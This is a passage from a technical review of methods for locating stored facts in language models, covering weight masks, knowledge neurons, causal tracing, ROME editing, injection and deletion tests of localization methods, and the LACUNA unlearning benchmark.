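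The size of the reversal depends on the size of the preceding update. If a mask weakens one layer, the next layer should reverse less, which would offset part of the mask's effect. Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the results of Bayazit and colleagues. It could affect searches in Gemma models, where a mask might have to cover two neighbouring layers to have its full effect.

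### Experiments that could decide

Researchers could test these explanations by training a mask, searching the original model again with that mask's weights excluded, and repeating the process. If the facts depend on one small set of weights, the later masks should soon become larger, less effective or more harmful to other knowledge. If there are many ways to disrupt the same facts, the search should keep succeeding. Masks trained with different seeds overlap little, which suggests that the search would succeed at least a few times. However, those masks do share some weights, and a search that excludes them might fail.

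Removing the weights selected by different masks, in every combination, could distinguish complete backup copies of a fact from partial contributions and steps in a chain. If they are copies, removing them should do little damage until the last one is gone. If they are partial contributions, the drops in the fact's log-probability should add up. If they are steps in a chain, removing a second step should do little further damage once one has failed. The test should use masks from searches that allow only weak suppression, because if one mask already silences the fact, there is no further effect to measure.

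The search might find a small, selective mask for any group of facts, whether or not the model stores them together. A control could test this by running the search on a dozen unrelated statements from the control set, matched to a real group for starting perplexity and repeated words. If the resulting masks are just as small and selective, then finding a mask for the "location" facts is no evidence that the model stores them together. If the masks for related facts contain clearly fewer weights, the way the model organizes those facts must have contributed to the result.

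None of these experiments can show directly where a fact is stored. To do that, researchers need either a fact that they put in a known location or a test of whether the selected weights are enough to restore the answer.

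## Do neuron attribution and causal tracing point to the same places?

A weight mask is more convincing if other methods, with different weaknesses, pick out the same part of the model. Two such methods are older than the GPT-2 study. Neuron attribution scores each neuron by its estimated contribution to the probability of a correct answer. Causal tracing corrupts a prompt, then restores internal activations one at a time to see which ones bring back the correct answer. Published results from the three methods point to different layers, partly because each method examines only some parts of the network.

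### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the MLP neurons that BERT-base uses to fill the gap in prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". BERT-base has twelve blocks with 3,072 MLP neurons each, the same as GPT-2 small. On a given prompt, a neuron has some value *w̄* at the position of the gap. If *P*(*v*) is the probability of "Dublin" when the experimenter fixes the neuron's value at *v*, the neuron's attribution score is

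$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha.$$

This method, called integrated gradients, adds up the slope of the probability as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value. The slope at the normal value alone could be misleading, because it may be close to zero even if the neuron made a large difference at lower values.

For a single neuron, the integral equals *P*(*w̄*) − *P*(0), which is the drop in probability from switching the neuron off. If "Dublin" has a probability of 16% with the neuron and 10% without it, the score is 0.06. The score therefore measures the effect of removal, as a mask does, but for one neuron at a time with all the others intact. If two neurons can each compensate for the loss of the other, both get a low score.

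Dai and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps and need 13.3 seconds on average for a fact with nine prompts. That is far too fast to have calculated each of the 36,864 neurons separately, so they probably scaled many neurons up together. A neuron's score would then be its share of a joint effect, which only approximates the effect of turning off that neuron alone.

Some neurons score highly because they deal with grammar or with one particular wording. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues use several wordings of each fact. They keep the neurons that reach 20% of the highest score on a prompt, then discard those that don't do so on a set share of the wordings. This share starts at 70%, and they adjust it for each relation until the average fact has between two and five neurons. Over 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The adjustment practically guarantees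 an average in this range, so the result isn't evidence that a fact takes up only four neurons.

Most of these neurons are in BERT's top layers. Two facts with the same relation share an average of 1.23 neurons, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Some of the neurons therefore seem to be more closely tied to a relation, such as "capital of", than to any single fact.

When Dai and colleagues set the neurons that attribution picked for a fact to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by 29% on average. Doubling the neurons' values raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for being highly active lowered it by just 1.5%. Attribution therefore finds neurons that matter to the answer, but the answer keeps 71% of its probability without them. The weight masks in GPT-2 small leave about a third of the probability, but they remove many more weights, and they were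 tested on a different model and different facts.

In the test most similar to applying a mask, Dai and colleagues erased whole relations. For each relation, they zeroed the output weights of the 20 neurons that appeared most often, a total of 15,360 weights.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450.0 | 2,996.0 | +1.1% |
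| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279.0 | 5,202.0 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58.0 | 140.0 | +10.1% |

For three of the four relations, the probability of the right answer fell by at least half, while the effects on other relations were much smaller. This is a good result for so few weights. But preserving other relations is easier than preserving other facts of the same form, which the GPT-2 masks had to do on WordNet.

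Dai and colleagues also collected texts from the web to see when the neurons become active. With the answer hidden, the average activation was 0.485 in texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer. It was close to zero in texts that mentioned only the subject, but in those texts the hidden word was random. The neurons might therefore respond to a gap that needs a certain kind of word, such as the name of a city, rather than to the particular fact.

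The method is still in use. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) compared the precision of several ways of locating knowledge neurons and chose a later variant of integrated gradients.

### Grammar in the same kind of neuron

If the procedure returns a handful of neurons for every fact, it might do the same for things that aren't facts. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this with grammar by running the search on sentences where BERT has to choose between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those" to agree with a noun.

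The search found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. It identified the plural neuron, in the tenth layer, for every pair of a noun with "these" or "those". It identified the singular neuron, in the eleventh, for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Switching off the plural neuron also made words such as "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not used them. These neurons lie in the same top layers as the neurons for facts, and measures of how concentrated the scores are gave similar results for the two kinds of neuron.

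Yet switching the neurons off rarely changed BERT's choice. On the main set of sentences, BERT still preferred the grammatical word 94.8% of the time, down from 100%. Niu and colleagues also cite tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded on between 1.66% and 47.86% of facts, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns", or patterns in how words occur together, rather than knowledge. Suppressing the plural neuron, for example, also made "scattered" less likely. That word is grammatical with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more common with plural ones.

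The grammar result is strong evidence that we learn little about facts in particular by finding a few high-scoring neurons. It's weaker evidence that the neurons don't store facts, since the same layers could hold both facts and grammar. The small effect on BERT's choices doesn't settle whether they do. Chen and colleagues' interchangeable groups of neurons would produce the same effect, because a search that scores neurons one by one can easily miss the backup groups.

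### Neurons for entities

A more recent neuron-level search looks for the subject of a fact instead of the whole fact. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or thing. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 28 layers, prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. To make neurons comparable, they expressed each activation as *z*, its distance in standard deviations from that neuron's average over 399 general prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

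$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}.$$

A neuron with *z*-values of 8 and 10 on two prompts scores 9²/1 = 81. One with values of 2 and 16 has the same mean but scores 9²/7 ≈ 12, because it responds less consistently. Unlike attribution, this score doesn't involve the model's answer, so Yona and colleagues needed separate experiments to test whether the neurons matter.

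For 99% of the 200 entities, the top neuron was in the first six layers. To suppress it, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors down to −3. For Barack Obama, this cut a recall score from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. This intervention is harsher than a mask, which corresponds to a factor of zero, because a negative factor reverses the neuron's contribution. The drop therefore doesn't show that recall would fail if the neuron were masked.

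Yona and colleagues also tested sufficiency. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of many entities, and then set one entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, a right answer appeared among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they set no entity's neuron or another entity's. They chose the best strength for each entity from nine options, which they acknowledge makes the result optimistic. Even so, the gap is large enough that the neuron must carry a good deal of information about which entity the question is about.

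Misspellings of "Barack Obama" mostly led to one neuron, and the name "Paris" in several scripts mostly led to another. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons represent an identity rather than a string of letters. But in their list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, and so do Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the search measures activity at that word, so some of these neurons may represent the word more than the entity.

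The result is also much weaker in other model families. The next table shows how many neurons passed the suppression test and how many of those also passed an injection test.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Suppressing the entity cell for Obama affects the model's recall of his birthplace, his party and his wife's name alike, because the model no longer properly identifies the subject of the prompt. An entity cell therefore isn't the location of a fact. The GPT-2 masks could do similar damage and still look specific to their target facts, because the control facts don't involve the target entities. If GPT-2 has similar neurons in its first layers, the masks couldn't reach them, but they could interfere with how later layers use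 those neurons' output.

### Restoring a corrupted prompt

Causal tracing instead assumes that if an activation carries the information the model needs to recall a fact, putting it back into a damaged run should restore the correct answer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ___".

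In the clean run, they save every internal activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject tokens, "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about. The third run repeats the corrupted one, except that they put back a single activation from the clean run and let the rest of the calculation continue from there. If *P*\* is the probability of "Seattle" in the corrupted run, the indirect effect of that activation is

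$$\text{IE} = P^*_{\text{restored}} - P^*.$$

Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 90% to 5%, and restoring one activation raises it to 45%. The indirect effect is then 40 percentage points, out of a total effect of 85.

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted one. Restoring one vector had the largest effect at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 (counting from 0), where it recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost. Activations at the prompt's last token also had a strong effect in the final layers, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them.

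They then tested the two sublayers separately. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention sublayer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, peaking for the ten layers around layer 17 (layers 13 to 22). Restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6 points there. At the last token of the prompt, attention recovered more, peaking at about 8 points for the ten layers around layer 32.

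In another test, Meng and colleagues restored a vector but froze the MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoration then lost its effect in the lowest layers but kept it in higher ones. Information about the subject evidently has to pass through the middle MLP layers before it helps with the answer. Freezing attention the same way did not produce this pattern. They propose that the middle MLP layers retrieve properties of the subject and that attention later copies the relevant one to the end of the prompt.

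Some facts don't follow the average pattern. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the important token was "Mitsubishi", not the last one. Niu and colleagues report that many individual facts don't show the division between an early and a late site, and they couldn't find it for grammar either.

Tracing also differs from masking because it tests for sufficiency rather than necessity. It locates information in activations, which change with every prompt, rather than in weights. A strong effect at layer 15 means that the vector there already carries useful information about the subject, but any layer up to that point could have supplied it.

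### Tracing and editing

To connect their traces to weights, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a fact by altering one MLP matrix. They treat the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs back into the token's vector as a memory of the kind described in the section on size, in which each input vector *k* calls up an output vector *v*. The edit changes the output for the subject's input *k*\* to a new vector *v*\* that makes the model give a different answer:

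$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}.$$

The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which inputs usually occur together and keeps the edit from disturbing other memories more than necessary. The edited matrix *Ŵ* maps *k*\* exactly to *v*\*. In GPT-2 XL, *Ŵ* has about 10 million weights, and an edit generally changes nearly all of them slightly. A mask can only remove weights, so it could only approximate such an edit if removing some of them happened to have a similar combined effect.

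In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits made a chosen false answer more likely than the true one in 100% of cases, after rounding, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. Edits carried over to new wordings best when made around the 18th layer, close to where the MLP traces peak. Meng and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that the middle MLP layers store the facts.

In Meng and colleagues' account, a fact with a strong causal trace at some layer should be easier to edit there than a fact with a weak trace. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. Many facts had their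 strongest traces well away from the layers that editing methods normally change.

Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. The comparison is a little unfair to tracing, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain apart from the failure at that layer. But they got similar results with other measures of success and with editing methods whose results varied more.

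One variant is especially relevant to masks because it changes the weights to make the true answer less likely, as the suppression loss does, instead of inserting a new one. Tracing didn't help predict where this would work either. It helped most with a variant that closely imitates tracing, in which the model is trained to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Across all variants and methods, tracing results explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer did.

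Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was in that layer before. They still think tracing shows where activations carry factual information, but they treat where to intervene as a separate question.

Niu and colleagues agree with this reassessment of tracing but reject the broader conclusion that understanding a model's mechanism may not help people change its behaviour. They attribute the weak results to methods that change only the MLP layers, when the answer also depends on attention. Their tests of ROME support their criticism of MLP edits. After an edit that changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada".

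The lesson applies only partly to masks, because a mask can only remove what is already there, while an edit can write something new into a layer that had no role in the fact. Hase and colleagues' results are still a reason not to treat a mask's position as the location of a fact, because they show that interventions in many different places can change what a model says.

### Where the mask weights lie

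Bayazit and colleagues found that the masks in GPT-2 small are densest in the attention sublayers of blocks 7 and 12. Within the attention heads, the masks removed the largest share of weights from the value matrices, which determine what a head copies from earlier tokens. They removed a smaller share from the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly a head draws on each token. The three heads that stood out were head 10 in block 7 and heads 1 and 9 in block 12.

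This suggests that the masks change what the heads copy more than which tokens they attend to. It fits Meng and colleagues' account fairly well, since they also find that attention in the upper half of the network carries information to the end of the prompt.

However, density can be misleading because Bayazit and colleagues measure it relative to the size of each sublayer, and an MLP sublayer has twice as many weights as an attention sublayer. Wherever the attention sublayer is less than twice as dense as the MLP sublayer, the MLP sublayer still contains most of the removed weights.

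The concentration in block 7 could also result from the lower limit on which blocks the mask could use. If the most useful weights were below that limit, the search might select weights in the nearest allowed block instead. The trial in which the mask could use all twelve blocks could test this, but Bayazit and colleagues don't report where the selected weights were in that trial.

The researchers found that no row or column of a matrix was densely removed, so no neuron lost all its inputs or outputs. They point out that this runs counter to a common view that interventions have to work on whole neurons. The result shows that suppressing a fact doesn't require removing neurons. But the search chooses each weight separately and is penalized for each one, so it doesn't particularly favor removing a complete row. A neuron could still be important to a fact if the mask disrupts that neuron by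 removing just a few of its weights.

The neuron masks for the same facts were in somewhat different places from the weight masks. They were much denser in the second MLP matrices, as well as in attention. The inputs to the second MLP matrices are the MLP neurons, the kind of unit that Dai and colleagues score. The model, facts and training procedure were the same, so the change of unit alone moved the search towards the MLP layers. The choice of unit could also explain some of the disagreement between neuron attribution and causal tracing.

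Three neuron masks for the same facts with different seeds also overlap far more than weight masks do, by 34–44% compared with 3–4%. Bayazit and colleagues attribute this partly to the neuron masks' larger size, but size explains little of it. Three random masks that each remove 4.8% of the network would overlap by only 0.08%. They would reach the observed overlap by chance only if all three were confined to the same 7% of the network and each removed about 70% of it.

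Removing only the neurons that all three masks share raised perplexity by 63.9 (38%) on the target facts and 3.5 (about 5%) on the control facts. Removing the weights that the weight masks share did not affect the target facts more than the control facts. Neuron masks therefore seem to contain a small stable core that matters more to the target facts than to others. This core might serve a whole class of statements, so it would be useful to check whether neuron masks for different facts share it.

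### What each method can find

The table compares the three methods as Dai, Meng and Bayazit and their colleagues used them.

| | Neuron attribution | Causal tracing | Weight mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One MLP neuron | One vector, or the outputs of ten neighbouring sublayers | One weight |
| Intervention | Raise the neuron from zero to its normal value | Restore a clean activation | Set all selected weights to zero together |
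| Facts per search | One, in about nine wordings | One, then averaged over 1,000 | 11 to 40 together |
| Corrupted prompt | No | Yes | No |
| Control for side effects | Tested after the search | None in the trace itself | Part of the training |
| Area searched | MLP neurons at the gap, all layers | All tokens, all layers | Upper half of the layers |
| Main location | Top layers of BERT-base | Middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at the subject, then attention at the end | Attention in blocks 7 and 12 of GPT-2 small |

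Much of the disagreement about layers arises because the two methods searched different layers. The masks for GPT-2 XL could use only layers 24 to 47, so they couldn't have found the site where the MLP effect peaks in causal tracing, at layers 13 to 22. Meng and colleagues didn't publish traces for GPT-2 small, but the same relative depth would be the fourth to sixth blocks, just below the masks' boundary at block 7.

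Information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers, so removing weights from the upper half does not change what the lower half computes. If GPT-2 XL recalls a fact in its middle MLP layers, it still does so after the mask is applied, and the mask can only stop later layers from using the result. The subnetwork would then be critical to expressing the fact without storing it. However, nobody has shown that recall happens this early for the WordNet facts, and the upper MLP layers could also hold part of the association.

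Neuron attribution also has limits. Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank the model fills in, so they couldn't have found the recall that Meng and colleagues report at the subject, and they left out attention entirely. The most influential neurons at the blank are in the top layers, which isn't surprising because those layers come just before the model chooses a word.

Causal tracing covers every layer and token, but it adds noise only to the subject. A part of the network that handles the relation, such as "is a type of", therefore works normally in the corrupted run, and restoring it does little to recover the answer. A weight mask can lower the answer's probability by damaging that part, as long as the model still recalls the control facts.

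Even where the search areas overlap, the results don't match closely. The late attention effect in GPT-2 XL is strongest around layer 32, roughly equivalent to the eighth to tenth blocks of GPT-2 small. The masks are densest on either side of that range. But matching layers by relative depth is only a rough guide. The facts also differ, since Meng and colleagues used named entities such as the Space Needle, while the masks in the GPT-2 study targeted common nouns such as "district".

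### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies applied all three methods to the same facts in the same model, although Meng and colleagues made two partial comparisons. In one, they computed integrated gradients on some of the prompts they had traced. The maps were scattered and didn't highlight the last subject token or the middle MLP layers. But they computed the gradients for whole vectors, not for single neurons filtered across different wordings of a fact, so this didn't test knowledge neurons.

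Meng and colleagues also edited facts in GPT-2 XL through knowledge neurons. The new answer was then more likely than the old one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before any edit and 100.0% after editing the same facts with ROME. Editing through knowledge neurons therefore barely works in GPT-2 XL, but attribution may still have picked the right neurons, because the two methods also write the new fact in different ways. Hase and colleagues' findings are another reason not to judge a location by how well an edit works there.

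A proper comparison could use GPT-2 XL and a few hundred facts about named entities that it completes correctly. Researchers would trace each fact, score its neurons at both the subject and the end of the prompt, and train a separate mask for it across all 48 layers. Mask training across all layers worked poorly in GPT-2 small, so it would need improvement first. Each method would then give every fact a profile across the layers. Profiles from different methods should agree better for the same fact than for two different facts with the same relation. If they agree equally well in both cases, the methods have found the path the model uses to produce such answers, not the location of any one fact.

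Researchers could also test each method's selection with the others' interventions. They could remove the highest-scoring neurons and measure the damage to control facts, as is done with masks. For a mask over all layers, they could save the original model's middle-layer MLP outputs at the subject's last token and insert them at the same token in the model that remains after the subnetwork is removed. If this restored the answer, the mask would have damaged recall at that point or earlier. If it didn't, the damage would lie at least partly in later layers or at other tokens, where the model turns what it has recalled into a word.

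## What happens when the true location is known?

Researchers could treat the neurons that attribution picks for a fact as its true location and score weight masks by how many of those neurons they include. A high score would show that the two methods agree, but not that either is right. They can agree, for example, because both tend to select from layers near the output. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, call this circular because nobody has an independent record of where the model stores the fact.

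Removing the weights a mask selects doesn't show that the mask found a fact's true location, because training chose those weights for the effect of removing them. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, located vectors that encode particular concepts and found that ablating them removes the associated knowledge. This is good evidence that the model needs those vectors, but the researchers still located them by searching a trained model.

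Experimenters can set the true location themselves by picking some weights, freezing the others, and teaching the model something new. Whatever it learns must then lie in the changes to the chosen weights, so the experimenters can test any localization method by comparing the weights it selects with the ones they trained.

### Sentences planted in chosen neurons

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) trained language models on 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models had previously been trained on older text. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, picked 0.1% or 1% of its MLP neurons at random, and trained only the weights that carry those neurons' outputs until the model had memorized the sentence almost perfectly.

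In this test, called INJ (for injection), a localization method has to find the chosen neurons. Chang and colleagues compared five methods:

- Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model predicts the sentence.
- Activations ranks neurons by the size of their contribution to the layer's output.
- Integrated gradients is the attribution method that Dai and colleagues used for knowledge neurons.
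- Slimming learns a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron and multiplies the neuron's activation by it.
- Hard Concrete learns a mask whose values are mostly exactly 0 or 1.

The table shows the percentage of planted neurons that each method found when the sentence was in 0.1% of the neurons and the method could also select 0.1%.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
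| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Zero-Out | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Activations | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All five methods did far better than chance, and the two learned masks did best. In GPT-2 small, about 37 neurons (0.1%) were planted, and Hard Concrete found about 21 of them when it selected that many. When it selected five times as many, roughly 184, it found 93.7% of the planted neurons, or about 35, but four in five of its selections were wrong.

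A method may be right to miss some of the planted neurons, since Chang and colleagues point out that a model may not use every neuron they trained. They tried to limit this by planting sentences in fewer neurons, and every method found a larger share of the planted neurons at 0.1% than at 1%.

The results are the best direct evidence that training a mask can find where a model stores something, but they apply to a different kind of mask from those in the GPT-2 study.

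### How a Hard Concrete mask works

Like the masks of Bayazit and colleagues, a Hard Concrete mask has a trainable number for each unit and uses random noise during training. If *a* is the trainable number for a neuron, *u* a random number between 0 and 1, and β the temperature, the program first computes

$$\hat{m} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{u}{1-u} + a\right)\right).$$

This value is always strictly between 0 and 1. The program stretches it to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off whatever lies outside 0 and 1:

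$$m = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,\hat{m} - 0.1)\big).$$

Suppose *a* is 0 and the temperature is 0.5. If *u* is 0.5, both values are 0.5, so the neuron runs at half strength. If *u* is 0.9, the first value is 0.988, stretching raises it to 1.085, and the cut lowers it to exactly 1. If *u* is 0.1, the mask value is exactly 0. With these settings, about 23% of draws give 0, another 23% give 1, and the rest fall in between. Raising *a* to 3 makes 86% of draws exactly 1.

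The intermediate values let gradients reach *a* without the straight-through estimator. The exact zeros and ones make the model run during training with neurons fully on or off, as it will when the experimenters remove the selection. Slimming, by contrast, tends to leave most neurons at intermediate values, so its training conditions are less like the final test.

The training loss adds the model's error on the sentence to a penalty on the expected number of neurons with a mask value above zero. Minimizing this loss favors a small set of neurons that can produce the sentence while the other MLP neurons are off. Chang and colleagues then rank the neurons by σ(*a*) and select a fixed percentage of their choosing from each layer.

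This is close to the expression-only variant in the GPT-2 study, which also trained a subnetwork to produce its targets and then removed it. Bayazit and colleagues' main method instead trains the remaining model to fail on the targets and preserve everything else. A good INJ score for Hard Concrete supports masking as a search method, but it doesn't show that a mask trained for selective suppression would select the same weights.

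### Deleting what a model memorized by itself

Chang and colleagues' second test, DEL (for deletion), uses texts that models memorized during ordinary training. They collected 505 such texts for each of the two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including poems, famous quotations, software licences and mailing addresses. Given the beginning of a text, the models predicted about 99% of the following tokens correctly. Nobody knows where these texts are stored, so Chang and colleagues removed the neurons that each method selected and measured the damage.

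The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on the target text after losing 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest. The figures in brackets are the average losses on the other memorized texts.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 (4.8) | 53.2 (10.5) | 57.7 (14.7) |
| Slimming | 57.8 (6.4) | 45.1 (7.0) | 48.7 (11.3) |
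| Zero-Out | 46.1 (4.8) | 25.9 (2.5) | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 (3.4) | 30.3 (2.1) | 32.3 (4.9) |
| Activations | 29.5 (4.7) | 25.5 (6.1) | 26.8 (8.1) |
| Random choice | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.3 (0.3) | 0.2 (0.2) |

The learned masks again did best on the targets. Chang and colleagues say that the two tests rank the methods consistently, which would suggest that successful removal is a fair sign of successful localization. The agreement isn't perfect. In both Pythia models, for example, Activations found more of the neurons in the 0.1% INJ test than integrated gradients did, but removing the neurons it selected did less damage to the target texts.

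Zero-Out directly measures the effect of removing each neuron, yet it was never the most effective method. Chang and colleagues conclude that the effects of removing neurons one at a time don't reliably predict the effect of removing many together. A learned mask accounts for these combinations. It is also faster to compute. For one text in Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete takes about a minute and Zero-Out takes about 8.5 hours.

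In GPT-2 XL, they also compared removing about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers with removing the same number from a single layer. Removing the spread-out neurons erased more of the target text than removing neurons from any single layer except the lowest, where removal damaged all the memorized texts. They take this as a sign that the model stores a text across many layers.

### Why other memorized texts suffer too

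Every method damaged texts other than its target. Hard Concrete looks worst in the Pythia models, partly because it did the most damage to its targets. It is fairer to compare selections that suppress the target about equally. Removing the 0.1% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected in Pythia-6.9B lowered the model's score by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on other texts. Removing the 0.5% that integrated gradients selected lowered it by 32.3 and 4.9. Compared this way, Hard Concrete was slightly more selective in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL, but clearly less selective in Pythia-2.8B.

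In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one mailing address also harmed recall of other addresses, and there was similar confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods fail to find the neurons specific to each text or the model uses shared neurons for related texts.

The way the masks were trained may also explain the damage to other texts. None of the five methods has a term that protects those texts, and in the GPT-2 study, masks trained without protection for control facts did enormous damage to them. Training a Hard Concrete mask doesn't favor neurons used for one poem over neurons used for all poetry. Researchers could add a protective term and repeat the test. If the damage to other texts fell while suppression of the target stayed strong, shared neurons couldn't be the whole explanation.

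Memorized texts do seem to share some parameters. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each parameter had contributed to learning 64 memorized texts in Pythia models. Setting 0.002% of Pythia-1B's parameters to zero stopped it from reproducing any of the texts word for word. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head had the same effect.

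Eichin and colleagues take the first result as causal evidence that they have located the memories. It seems more likely that they found machinery the model uses to recall memorized text in general, since one attention head is an implausible place to store dozens of unrelated texts. They describe a shared mechanism in the first layer, and their other results suggest that memorization is spread across the model. Chang and colleagues removed only MLP neurons, so this attention head can't explain the damage they saw, but the MLP layers could contain similar shared parts.

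### Personal data in scattered weights

Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA, a larger test at the level of single weights. It is a testbed for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer gives out certain information. They divided 1,200 made-up people, with email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details, into six groups. They assigned each group a random 5% of the weights, with no overlap between groups, and excluded the token embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks.

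Boglioni and colleagues then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Ordinary text could change every weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. Mixing in ordinary text improves on INJ, where the model learned a single sentence with nothing to keep its general abilities intact. The models' scores on general tests barely changed. They also trained a classifier to recognize the assigned weights from their values, and it did little better than guessing.

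The people to forget come from three groups and the people to retain from three others, so the information to forget is in 15% of the available weights. For each of four kinds of detail, the test uses 100 people to forget and 100 to retain. The details to forget are always of a different kind from the details to retain, because some methods did badly in early trials when both were of the same kind. This makes the task easier than that of the WordNet masks, which had to spare other facts of the same form.

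To measure precision, they score each weight by how much the unlearning method changed it, or by how far the method reversed the change from planting. They then compute the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the true 15% scores higher than one chosen randomly from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They try several ways of scoring the weights and report the highest AUC, which favours the methods.

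Boglioni and colleagues compared three existing methods with an "oracle" that is given the true 15% and changes only that. AlphaEdit builds on ROME and edits MLP matrices in a few layers. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change. SimNPO trains the model away from the unwanted answers and can change any weight. The table gives the precision in the smaller model and the percentage of tokens in the unwanted answers that the model still got right.

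| Method | Precision (AUC) | Email address | Phone number | Birth city | Driver's licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 39.4 | 56.6 | 64.9 |
| MemFlex | 0.500–0.501 | 36.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515–0.516 | 17.7 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Oracle | 0.913–0.915 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

MemFlex completely erased birth cities and licence numbers, but the weights it changed were no more likely to be the right ones than weights picked at random. SimNPO was hardly better at targeting the right weights. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with SimNPO scoring between 0.512 and 0.516. A model can therefore stop giving an answer even when the changes don't specifically target the weights where it was learned.

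AlphaEdit was almost certain to score 0.5. Edits of its type change nearly all the weights in a matrix, so they can't follow the pattern of the true weights, which LACUNA scatters at random within every matrix. The test is much fairer to methods that can treat each weight separately.

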